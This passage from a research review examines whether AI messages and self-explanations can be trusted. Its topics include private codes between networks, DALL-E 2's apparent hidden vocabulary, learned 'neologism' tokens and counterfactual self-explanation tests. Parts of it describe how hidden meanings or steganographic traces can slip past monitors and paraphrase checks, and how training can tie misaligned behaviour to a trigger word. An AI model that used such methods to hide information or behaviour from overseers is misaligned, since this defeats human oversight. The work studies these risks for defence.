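The left side is the monitor's success with the relabelled writer. The right side is its success with the original writer when it misreads each message as its replacement, for example by taking "apple" to mean a knife. The two sides are equal because changing the writer's convention lowers the monitor's success as much as a matching misunderstanding by the monitor does.

No round-trip score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a monitor will identify the true claim. If the relabelling swaps each true claim with a false one that is also among the monitor's candidates, the monitor will rank the false claim above the true one, and the score will not change.

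The propositions don't show how often training produces such a swap. Denamganaï notes that high scores and readable messages might still go together in practice. Starting with ordinary English also gives a model some protection against a swap, because a half-finished swap causes mistakes. In the button game, if both players follow the ordinary meanings more than half the time, they end up always following them. This protection may be weaker for a word like "punk", which a speaker describing ordinary photographs rarely needs for anything else.

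### Three checks and their blind spots

A tester can give the message to a reader that was not trained with the writer, paraphrase the message before the usual reader sees it, or compare its claims with known facts. Each check detects different problems.

| Problem | Independent reader | Paraphrase | Known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden traces, as in CycleGAN's maps | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
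| Swapped words, as with the apple and the knife | Detects it | May miss it | Detects it |
| A true sentence with an extra private meaning, as in "Mike has a hat" | Detects it | May miss it | Misses it |

An independent reader can reveal the convention only if it doesn't share it, and two models with similar training might share it. The reader may also do worse just because it is less capable or knows less about the task. In the strategy game, Jacob and colleagues paired their listeners with a speaker that had only imitated human players. With extra training, the listener that had learned from one speaker dropped from an 87% win rate to 59%, and the listener that had learned from three dropped from 91% to 67%. The second listener's smaller drop is consistent with less drift, but the new speaker's weaker strategy probably caused part of both drops.

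A tester can separate skill from familiarity by having the writer's partner and another reader also read messages written by people. If the partner does better only on the writer's messages, the pair is more likely to share a private convention. Denamganaï swapped readers between two natural language autoencoders and found some evidence of such an advantage in one of them.

The reader used for testing also has to be different from the one used in training. In the experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, the fixed listener was a good guide to human performance as long as the speakers trained with a different listener. When the researchers used the fixed listener to reward the speaker that chose among captions, the listener's success rate rose to 93%, compared with 86% for people. With the speaker that learned from captions and the game at once, the listener scored 80% and people scored 68%.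 Before this training, the fixed listener had matched people's scores with each speaker.

Paraphrasing a text, roughly like compressing CycleGAN's maps as JPEGs, keeps the ordinary content and disturbs everything else, so information hidden in the exact choice or order of words should disappear. But a swapped meaning may survive. If the paraphrase changes "knife" to "blade", a reader that has learned to treat every mention of a knife as an apple could still answer "apple". A lower score after paraphrasing also doesn't prove that the text contained a hidden code, since the paraphrase may have lost a detail that mattered.

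Checking facts is the most direct way to expose swapped words, because someone can open the box and find an apple. One false statement could be an ordinary mistake. A convention is more likely if the same wrong word keeps appearing and the partner keeps recovering the right object, as happened with "punk". But this check can't find information hidden in a true statement, such as "Mike has a hat", or a photograph hidden in an accurate map.

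Fact-checking also works best on the claims for which an overseer least needs an explanation of the model's activation. Denamganaï proves that if the text a model has read settles whether a claim is true, such an explanation can't contain more information about the claim than the text does, so an overseer could read the text instead. Claims about what a model plans or why it chose an answer are harder to check, and a writer that is accurate about the checkable claims may still be wrong about the harder ones.

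## Do models give words meanings that people do not?

CycleGAN and the translation networks developed private codes because training rewarded pairs of networks, one writing and the other reading, for succeeding together. Developers train most models to match human text and pictures, so it's less obvious why those models would give words their own meanings. In 2022, two computer scientists said they had found such words in DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time.

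### DALL-E 2's word for birds

When a prompt called for writing in the picture, DALL-E 2 usually drew gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, copied out the gibberish and fed it back as a new prompt. Their best-known example began with the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles," which produced a picture containing the words "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". As prompts, "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. A picture of two whales talking about food contained something like "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced pictures of seafood.

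The phrases also seemed to combine with other words. Daras and Dimakis could ask for a cartoon "apoploe vesrreaitais" and get a cartoon bird. Another phrase from the farmers, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", seemed to mean bugs. When they asked for the bird phrase "eating" the bug phrase, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

Their paper reports that the bug phrase produced bugs in only about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. The bird phrase was much more reliable, but in some styles it produced flying insects. Other gibberish led to unrelated pictures, and finding phrases that worked took a lot of experimentation. The published examples are therefore the best of an unknown number of attempts.

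The scoring was also generous. The farmers were supposed to be talking about vegetables, so the bird phrase would fail a strict round-trip test. Daras and Dimakis suggest that the farmers were talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables, but by that standard a phrase for rain or tractors would have counted too. More importantly, they don't report that DALL-E 2 wrote "Apoploe vesrreaitais" when they asked for birds. They found that it drew birds when given the phrase, which is a much weaker result than finding a phrase that it used for birds in both directions.

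### What happened when others tried it

*Reading tea leaves*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes an informal attempt to repeat the experiment. These are some of the results.

| Original request | Gibberish in the picture | What the gibberish gave as a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A message in tea leaves | "Te at Ecnge" | Cups of tea, tea growing on mountains and a stork |
| Marshmallow shapes from Lucky Charms, a breakfast cereal | "lramioicss" | One picture with marshmallows and five that might be collections of food |
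| The same | "crammmuts" | Food, often in small round pieces or in bowls |
| A list of common mammals | "cnlomeno" | Food in bowls and grand architecture |
| The same | "Callmas" | Snails, pinecones and walnuts |

The blogger also tried "wltlttf", a string of letters from an old paint-colour naming program unrelated to DALL-E 2, and again got a crisp, recognisable set of pictures. A 2022 article in The Conversation suggests this might happen because DALL-E 2 had no way to flag a prompt as unintelligible, so it drew something for any input. A clear picture therefore doesn't show that the prompt meant anything.

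The blogger still guessed that the gibberish wasn't random. Some of it looks like a misspelling of the request. "Te at Ecnge" contains the letters of "tea", and another label in the mammal picture read "Commmals". If a model can partly read its own misspellings, it will sometimes draw the right kind of picture from them, even without a new vocabulary.

The bird phrase may have a similar explanation. The article in The Conversation points out that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name for the swift family. DALL-E 2 processed text as tokens, so an invented word could share fragments with real bird names. Daras and Dimakis had looked for misspelled words from other languages and found none. They suspected that CLIP, the model that turned DALL-E 2's prompts into vectors, placed the phrase close to "bird". Both explanations could be true, since shared fragments can bring two vectors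 close together. But outsiders could use DALL-E 2 only by sending it prompts, so they couldn't check either explanation.

A better test would have collected all the gibberish from, say, ten different requests, mixed in some random strings, and had DALL-E 2 make pictures from each string. People who didn't know where each string came from would then match the pictures to the requests. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Without a test like this, the evidence supports only the conclusion that a few odd strings had fairly stable effects on DALL-E 2 and that some of its lettering was related to the request. The experiments don't establish that it had a vocabulary of its own.

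### Garbled text that models can interpret

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, turned short passages into jumbles of words, word fragments and symbols, then asked language models questions about them in normal English. One set of passages was about things that don't exist, so models couldn't answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 easy mathematics problems. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the words of each passage and mixed in special characters.

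The table shows how often five models answered correctly. The researchers had produced the garbled passages with the help of two other models.

| Model | Facts: normal | Facts: shuffled | Facts: garbled | Maths: normal | Maths: shuffled | Maths: garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
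| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |

All five models did better on the garbled passages than on the shuffled ones, so the garbled passages preserved something that shuffling destroys. They worked on models that had no part in producing them, so they can't depend on a convention private to one model, though they could still depend on tendencies that many models share.

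But the strings are easier to understand than they look. One stands for a sentence saying that the stock price of GoldMine Inc. rose by 20% last week. Among bits of code and German, it still contains "stock", "price", "last", "Inc.", "20%" and "GoldMine", so a patient person could probably guess most of the meaning. Duan and colleagues describe such strings as incomprehensible to people, but their comparison includes no human readers. When they excluded the original words, the results were much worse.

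Their experiments suggest that models pick out the familiar words and use the question to put them in order. When the researchers deleted tokens one at a time, deleting those from the original passage generally changed the model's final activation the most. As Llama 3 8B processed the question, its activations for the garbled passage also became more like those for the normal one, especially at the question's key words. In one case, the keywords came in the order "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives". When the researchers converted activations from the middle of the model into words, they found the more natural order "Ruiz", "receives", "salary".

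The question therefore helps the model interpret the string. Duan and colleagues note that the same string might have a different effect in an unrelated context. This also helps explain the lower scores in mathematics, where the model has to find the numbers 7, 5 and 14 in a passage about starfish and also work out which number refers to the starfish and which to their arms.

Models can get better at understanding garbled text with practice. After Duan and colleagues trained four models on garbled mathematics problems, the models solved an average of 31.8% of new garbled problems, compared with 20.6% after training on normal versions. The skill seems to depend partly on familiarity.

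An earlier study, *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023), found signs that models process text in stranger ways. It compared how well prompts written by people and prompts found by a program got models to recall facts, such as which continent a place is on. One of the program's prompts consisted of the word "Antarctica", an equals sign and some jumbled fragments. With OPT-1.3b, a small model from Meta, human prompts gave the right answer 28.8% of the time and the program's prompts 46.1%.

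The two kinds of prompt also activated different parts of the model. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between active units was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind, but 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. These figures also cover a third kind, made of vectors that match no words. The researchers suggest that models process such prompts by a separate route that has little to do with language.

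This needn't conflict with the results of Duan and colleagues. Their strings carry the content of a whole passage, while the prompts in the older study only have to trigger one kind of answer. The older study also used much smaller models, and the overlap between different kinds of prompt was somewhat higher in the larger of its two models.

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) reports that fewer than 20% of its garbled prompts still worked after one token was removed, whereas a language should still be understandable with a word missing. None of these studies shows models writing such strings to communicate. Researchers found the strings by searching for them, but some reasoning models put odd words into their chains of thought without being asked.

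### Teaching a model a new word

It's easier to study a word's meaning for a model if the researchers decide what the word should do. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed a way to do this, called neologism learning, in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). It has three steps:

1. The researchers add a new token to the model's vocabulary, such as "~short".
2. They put it into requests, as in "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer", and pair each request with an answer of the desired kind.
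3. They train only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model.

The rest of the model stays frozen. In the simplest version, training looks for the embedding e that minimizes

−log P(y | x, e)

on average over the examples, where x is the request and y the desired answer. A model without the new word in its prompt behaves exactly as before, so any change in its answers must come from the word.

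In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using only examples of the desired answers, never descriptions of them. They then asked the model what the words meant. Gemma still gave a fair description of a word that made it answer incorrectly, calling such answers "a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

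A description like this could be a lucky guess or an invention. To check it, the researchers put the description into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation. It's a round trip in which the model turns the word into English and then acts on the English. The score is the share of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples that the description closes:

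(score with description − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for a word meaning "single sentence" averaged 1.2. Gemma gave "statement" as one synonym for this word. Asking for "a statement answer" reduced the average to 7.0 sentences, which closed 86% of the gap to the training examples.

| What the word should do | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
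|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Long descriptions worked much better than single synonyms, but Gemma had help writing them. It answered 12 questions about each word, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemini could have based the instruction on the style of Gemma's answers as well as their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the "like" word, because Gemma's answers were full of "like".

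A description can also score high without meaning the same as the word. The training examples for "wrong answers" contained factual mistakes and other serious flaws, but the description told Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters, or to break off in the middle. Such answers closed 127% of the gap and are certainly wrong, but in a very different way from factual mistakes.

### Is "lack" a word for "brief"?

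The most famous result came from an early, informal experiment with a word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its list included "lack". According to their blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, they first took this for a failure because they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise". But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When they asked for a lack answer about how to make tiramisu, it listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, then added "Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

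Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, meaning words that look odd or unrelated to people but reliably cause the same behaviour in models. These would be real, if harmless, examples of words that models understand differently from people, but "lack" has a more ordinary explanation.

In its full reply, which is in the paper's appendix, Gemma first wrongly claimed that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". It then gave ten sensible synonyms for "without", including "absence", "zero" and "void". "Lack" was second on that list, so Gemma never offered it as a word for brevity. "A lack answer" isn't normal English, but a person who had to guess what it meant might well give an answer with most things left out.

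The result with Gemini supports the same conclusion. Gemini had never seen the new word, so its short answers must have come from how it interprets the ordinary word "lack" in that request. Hewitt and colleagues infer that machines share a meaning for "lack" that people don't, but they didn't test the request on people. If people also wrote shorter answers, "lack" wouldn't be a synonym only for machines.

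Two other explanations are less likely. The effect doesn't come simply from putting an odd noun before "answer", at least in Gemma, because "a record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences. As far as the researchers could tell, Gemma also didn't confuse "lack" with a word such as "laconic", since the two share no tokens. They noticed that "lack" produced a terser style than an explicit request for a single sentence, which makes it a useful prompt. But by their measure it closed about 65% of the gap, less than the unsurprising word "statement" did.

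Many of the other odd synonyms probably come from the existing words whose embeddings the researchers copied to give each new word a starting point. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The word for using "like" started as "single", and Gemma offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Training seems to have changed how Gemma responded to the new words more than how it described them.

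This would also explain why most of the synonyms had so little effect. "Solitary" and the others closed at most 5% of the gap for "like". Where a leftover synonym did work, the reason is often clear. For example, someone who asks for a "precise" answer may well want a shorter one.

### New words in other models

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method with Mistral 7B in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They used one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. Both words started from "general". This time the model's synonyms were mostly ordinary: "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct" for the first word, and "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple" for the second.

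When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe the children's word, though, it sometimes invented words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained the second as making things simple and easy to understand for everyone. Park and colleagues suspect that the invented words were failed attempts to write the new token, which had appeared only in requests and never in answers. Hewitt and colleagues had prevented Gemma from writing its new words. A plug-in evaluation could show whether "a poornessily answer" affects Mistral, but Park and colleagues leave the invented words to future research.

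A new word can also steer a model's writing without the model being able to recognise the quality the word stands for. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on two small Qwen models by asking whether a passage showed that quality, and which of two passages showed more of it. When they had trained the word only through requests such as "Give me a ~concept answer", the model failed to answer reliably in 11 of 12 trials. When the training also included questions about the word, the model answered reliably almost every time. Hewitt and colleagues trained their words only through requests in their main experiments, which may be another reason why Gemma's synonyms were poor.

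New words are also limited in what they can store. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes one word trained on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another trained on a similar article about an invented tower in Montevideo. The model could answer factual questions accurately with the first word, but the second didn't store the new facts faithfully. A learned word seems to work mainly by pointing to something the model already knows.

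### A meaning that typed English doesn't reach

Africa and Holmes also created what may be the clearest example of a meaning that English words fail to capture, while trying to solve a practical problem. Developers sometimes have to train a model on data that includes bad behaviour. One defence is to label the bad examples with an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice", so that the model learns to behave that way mainly when it sees the label. But any user can type the label and trigger the behaviour.

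Researchers replaced the English label with a learned word and removed the word before release. After this training, a Qwen model given the English instruction produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% after training with the English label. The model still had the bad behaviour, because it came back when the researchers restored the word.

They then compared the model's activations after the learned word with its activations after about 1,040 typed prompts, including descriptions of the behaviour, translations and the model's own synonyms for the word. On the sports and finance tasks, no prompt produced activations close to those after the learned word in any of the three models they measured. The same was true of most other tasks, but harassment was the exception in two of the models.

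In Gemma and OLMo, the word's activation was close to those of some typed prompts until the researchers trained the rest of the model on the labelled examples. This fits with the success of Gemma's long descriptions, which Hewitt and colleagues tested on a frozen model. English may no longer describe such a word well once the model itself changes.

The separation isn't absolute, since attackers with access to the weights of Gemma and OLMo could bring back part of the behaviour. Still, the word shows that asking a model for synonyms can fail to reveal what a word does to it. Comparing activations and testing behaviour with the actual word both exposed the difference. People built this word on purpose, so it isn't evidence that models develop such words themselves.

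### Telephone games with pictures

A model could also use words in their ordinary senses but connect the things they refer to in unusual ways. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, looked for such connections using a version of the game of telephone. They asked for a picture of two things, such as a cow and a can of Coke. One model drew the picture, another described it, and the description became the next prompt. If either thing disappeared or turned into something else, the researchers took this as a sign that the system connected the two only weakly.

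They repeated each game r times with n rounds and computed

F(A, B) = 1 / (r × n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ(A, B)

where Iᵢⱼ is 1 if the description in round j of game i contains both A and B, and 0 if it doesn't. In the main experiment, r was 3 and n was 5. A pair that appeared together in 12 of the 15 descriptions would score 0.8.

The researchers listed 150 common things and tested 400 of the 11,175 possible pairs on GPT-4o and DALL-E 3. In 246 cases, at least one description lacked one of the two things. In examples from the paper, a cow beside a doughnut became a pig, and a dog on a television became a dog in a picture frame and remained so. In another example, a cow and a Coke were both preserved.

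Zhao and colleagues call the pattern of strong and weak connections a "hidden language". The strength of a connection was barely correlated with how similar the two things were in meaning (0.05) or appearance (−0.18). But the pattern was partly shared between companies. Scores for OpenAI's models correlated at about 0.5 with those for models from StepFun and Qwen, two Chinese developers.

Some of the losses have nothing to do with connections, however. When the prompt asked for only one thing, it disappeared or changed in 26.4% of cases. If each thing in a pair independently had that chance of being lost, at least one would be lost in 1 − 0.736² = 46% of cases. The actual figure for pairs was 61.5% over three games. Much of the loss in pairs could therefore come from things that are hard to draw or describe.

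A cow and a Coke can may survive together because both are easy to recognise. This could also explain the agreement between different companies' models, since an object that is hard for one image generator is often hard for another. Playing the game with each object alone, then comparing the pair's survival rate with the product of the two separate rates, would control for this.

The researchers preferred a more interesting explanation. They told two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, that cows and Coke were "closely related" and asked why. The answer was that Coke is often sold near milk, and milk cartons often have cows on them. But when told that two objects are related, a good reasoning model can find a link between almost any pair, so this answer is weak evidence that GPT-4o or DALL-E 3 links the two.

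Connections between ideas can still help predict what a system will get wrong. Prompts that asked for something on a television screen failed in 74% of cases, and adding "cartoon style" reduced this to 42.7%. Zhao and colleagues interpret the cartoon as linking two weakly connected ideas. The addition could also have made the prompt clearer, since cartoons are common on television.

Confirming a hidden connection would require evidence from inside the models. Zhao and colleagues took a small step toward this by using CLIP to compare pictures and captions. In one example, CLIP matched a picture of a cow and a doughnut more closely with "pig and doughnut". But they checked only a few examples, and a different model described the pictures in the main experiment.

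A stronger test would use an open model such as BAGEL. Researchers could measure whether a picture of a cow beside a doughnut also activates the model's representation of a pig, then check whether such measurements predict the results of new games. They could also weaken the pig representation while the model processes the picture. If the cow then survived more often, and weakening an unrelated representation made no difference, the connection to the pig would be a cause of the mistake.

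## Does a model's account of its own decisions hold when tested on the model?

Hewitt and colleagues checked Gemma's description of a new word by replacing the word with the description in a prompt. A tester can check a model's explanation of a decision in a similar way. If a model rejects a job applicant and gives the applicant's biology degree as the reason, changing the degree should change the decision.

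Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) turned this idea into a round trip in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*. The model edits the input so that its answer should change, then judges the edited version in a fresh context. The edited input is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation because it describes a case the model would supposedly have decided differently.

### One film review in three steps

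One of their examples is a review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. Llama 2 70B went through these steps:

1. It classified the original review. The reviewer calls the film awful, complains that it seems to be set in America and that Ned has an Irish accent, and says it is the worst film in a long time. The model answered "negative".
2. It rewrote the review to reverse the sentiment, with an instruction to make as few edits as possible. It changed "awful" to "fantastic" and "worst" to "best". It also changed "important" to "unimportant", moved the apparent setting to Australia and gave Ned an Australian accent.
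3. It classified the rewritten review in a new session and answered "positive".

The rewrite passed, because the answer changed as intended. Researchers call such an edit valid. If yᵢ′ is the answer the model was aiming for and f(xᵢ′) is the answer it gives to its edited text, then

validity = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′]

where 1[…] counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

An edit offered as an explanation also has to be small to be useful. Llama's edit changed so much that a reader can't tell whether the accent influenced the first answer. When the prompt named the target sentiment instead of asking for the opposite, the model wrote an almost entirely new review, which also passed.

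Madsen and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. The model either listed the words that mattered or blacked them out itself, then classified the text without them. If it had picked the right words, it should answer "unknown". The results depended heavily on the model and the task. For film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals worked well on film reviews but not on the other three tasks.

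### Why the first answer has to be out of sight

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) ran the test on seven open models and six datasets. When simply asked for an edit, six of the seven models produced valid edits of single-sentence film reviews at least 84% of the time. But the valid edits were large, with an average edit distance between 42% and 80% of the text's length, depending on the model. On school mathematics problems, where the edit had to produce a particular new answer, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time with the simple request. When the models first had to identify the parts of the problem behind their answer and then change only those, Mistral Small 24B rose from 0% to over 70%, but the others stayed at 10% or below.

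They also repeated the last step with the original answer and the editing request still in the conversation. The table shows results for the plain request.

| Model and task | Valid in a fresh context | Valid with the conversation in view |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, mathematics | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 6% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, estimating income | 67% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled), film reviews | 92% | 54% |
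| Llama 3.1 8B, financial news | 65% | 35% |

The mathematics scores jumped, probably because the model copied the target answer from the editing request. Some scores fell, perhaps because the model stuck to its first answer.

### Large edits that work and small ones that don't

Finding the smallest possible edit to a film review would mean searching an enormous number of possible sentences. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this by using descriptions with only two to four features. In one task, the model estimates from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. There are only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers collected the model's answer to each one and knew exactly where it changed.

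They measured the size of an edit as

d(x, x′) = (1/p) × Σ |xₖ − xₖ′| / rangeₖ

where p is the number of features and rangeₖ is the full range of feature k. The excess distance is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest edit that would have worked.

Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old with a high-school diploma earns less than $50,000, and the smallest edit that would change its answer is raising the age to 38. Ages run from 17 to 96, so this edit has a size of ½ × 8/79, or 0.05. If the model instead suggests a 45-year-old with a bachelor's degree, five steps up a 24-level education scale, its edit has a size of ½ × (15/79 + 5/23), or 0.20, an excess of 0.15 over the smallest edit.

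The table compares edits made without a size limit to edits made when the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work. The house-price task asks whether a house costs more than $1.5 million.

| Model and task | No limit: valid | No limit: excess | Smallest edit: valid | Smallest edit: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, income | 99.5% | 0.11 | 67% | 0.02 |
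| GPT-4.1, income | 99.5% | 0.15 | 52% | 0.03 |
| o3, house prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, house prices | 99.9% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1, house prices | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 |

With no limit on the size of the edit, the models nearly always changed their answers, but they did so with much larger edits than necessary. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest one available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. This requires knowing that big houses cost more, but not knowing anything about o3. When the models tried to make the smallest edit, it was usually too small to change the answer. The tiny excess distances in the last column make the models look better than they were, because they cover only valid edits, and a very small edit is valid mainly when the starting point was already close to the threshold.

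### Does the prompt help?

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking for the edit: a plain request, a request with the model's first answer still in view, and a request to list the decisive words before changing them. The study tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on judging whether one statement follows from another.

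Model size mattered far more than the prompt. On film reviews, the average share of edits that changed the answer rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' main table, the larger model of the same family leads in 12 of 18 comparisons, with one tie, although they write that smaller models did better. The very low scores may have little to do with explanation, because a model that calls almost every review positive will rarely change its answer, however well it edits.

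Keeping the first answer in view during editing gave the highest score in 12 of 20 comparisons. This setup avoids the copying problem because the model still judged the edited text separately.

Kalyvas and colleagues found that when models were asked to list the decisive words first, more of their edits fell on passages that people had marked as evidence. For Qwen 32B on film reviews, this share rose from 43% to 60%, while the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 92% to 82%. They conclude that this prompt makes explanations look better while making them less faithful. That holds for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, but not overall. Averaged over all 20 comparisons in their results, 63% of these edits changed the answer, compared with 62% for the plain request and 65% when the model could see its first answer.

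### What a failed edit means

A model may fail because it doesn't know its own decision rule, can't write the edit, or describes how people would decide instead of how it decides.

In the mathematics problems, a model can easily fail at editing the problem. In one problem, jelly beans bring a box to 2 pounds, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans are added, and gummy worms double the total to 16 pounds. A Llama model that had to edit the problem so that the answer became 25 raised the first weight to 3 pounds. That made the correct answer 22 (3.5 pounds would have worked), and in a fresh context the model answered 26. Because the model got both the edit and the solution wrong, the failure is weak evidence about its self-knowledge.

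Mayne and colleagues tested whether their models had similar trouble. Given four alternatives, o3 always picked the one closest to a starting point, and the two DeepSeek reasoning models did so at least 98% of the time, so their failures didn't come from an inability to measure the size of an edit. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so unstable answers weren't the main problem either.

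That makes missing self-knowledge more likely. In 30 reasoning traces the researchers read, one of the DeepSeek models never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if it were explaining some other model. Telling it to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits raised validity only from 21% to 23%. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) got a better balance between validity and small edits by giving models repeated feedback, including on their confidence. This also suggests that models can often write a suitable edit once they are told how they would respond to it.

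A more direct test involves no writing. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with the applicant's race and gender included. They then asked what the model would have decided without knowing either. They got the true answer by deleting those details and asking in a fresh context. The table shows the average distance from that answer, measured in the log-odds of "yes" against "no".

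| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full description and the ordinary question | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The full description and a request to imagine not knowing | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Both versions, with a request to consider only the redacted one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Both models would have come closer to reproducing their own answers by ignoring the request and answering as usual. A large shift in log-odds doesn't always change a yes to a no, and the request may have pushed the models towards "yes". Still, they couldn't reproduce their own answers, even when given the redacted text. When Christian and Mazor let the models send questions to a fresh copy of themselves, GPT-4.1 did so in 35% of the cases where it had to imagine not knowing.

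It is harder to rule out that a model is describing how people decide rather than how it does. Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 for edits to film reviews that would change its own classification, and separately for edits that would change a human's. The wording made little difference to whether the edits changed the model's classification. That could mean the model has no special knowledge of itself, or that it judges the reviews much as people do, so describing people would be enough to pass the test.

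*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two models to make choices by giving random weights to the attributes of each option, so common sense couldn't reveal the weights. In separate conversations, the models reported how much each attribute mattered to them. Their reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, while guesses by untrained models showed almost no correlation. Practice at accurate reporting raised the correlations to about 0.75. The models therefore knew something about their own preferences, but they may have learned it as a fact about themselves during training rather than by observing how they decide.

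*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an earlier test in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow. All of them did only slightly better than chance.

None of these failures suggests that the model has a private convention for what words mean. A model can wrongly predict how many bedrooms would change its decision and still use "bedroom" in the ordinary sense.

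### Training models to predict themselves

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system for explaining the odd things models do in real conversations, which are more complex than film reviews and house prices. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

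In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the two inputs a and b, it appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names max and min had apparently misled the model.

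Karvonen and colleagues used about 37,000 such experiments to train Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 to train Qwen3.5-397B. After each of its replies, the model had to answer yes or no to whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. They then tested whether the models could predict if removing a hint from the prompt would change their answer, a kind of question absent from the training. The hint was either the user's opinion on a moral dilemma or a clue in an exam question. The table gives accuracy, calculated from the published error rates. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 made the same predictions from the transcript alone.

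| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam clue | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam clue | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

The training carried over unevenly to hints. The larger model still answered "no" too often, even where it gave "yes" a higher probability for the hints that mattered. On new CHIVE experiments, including some based on conversations from an automated safety-testing tool, both models did about as well as Opus at ranking edits that mattered above edits that didn't.

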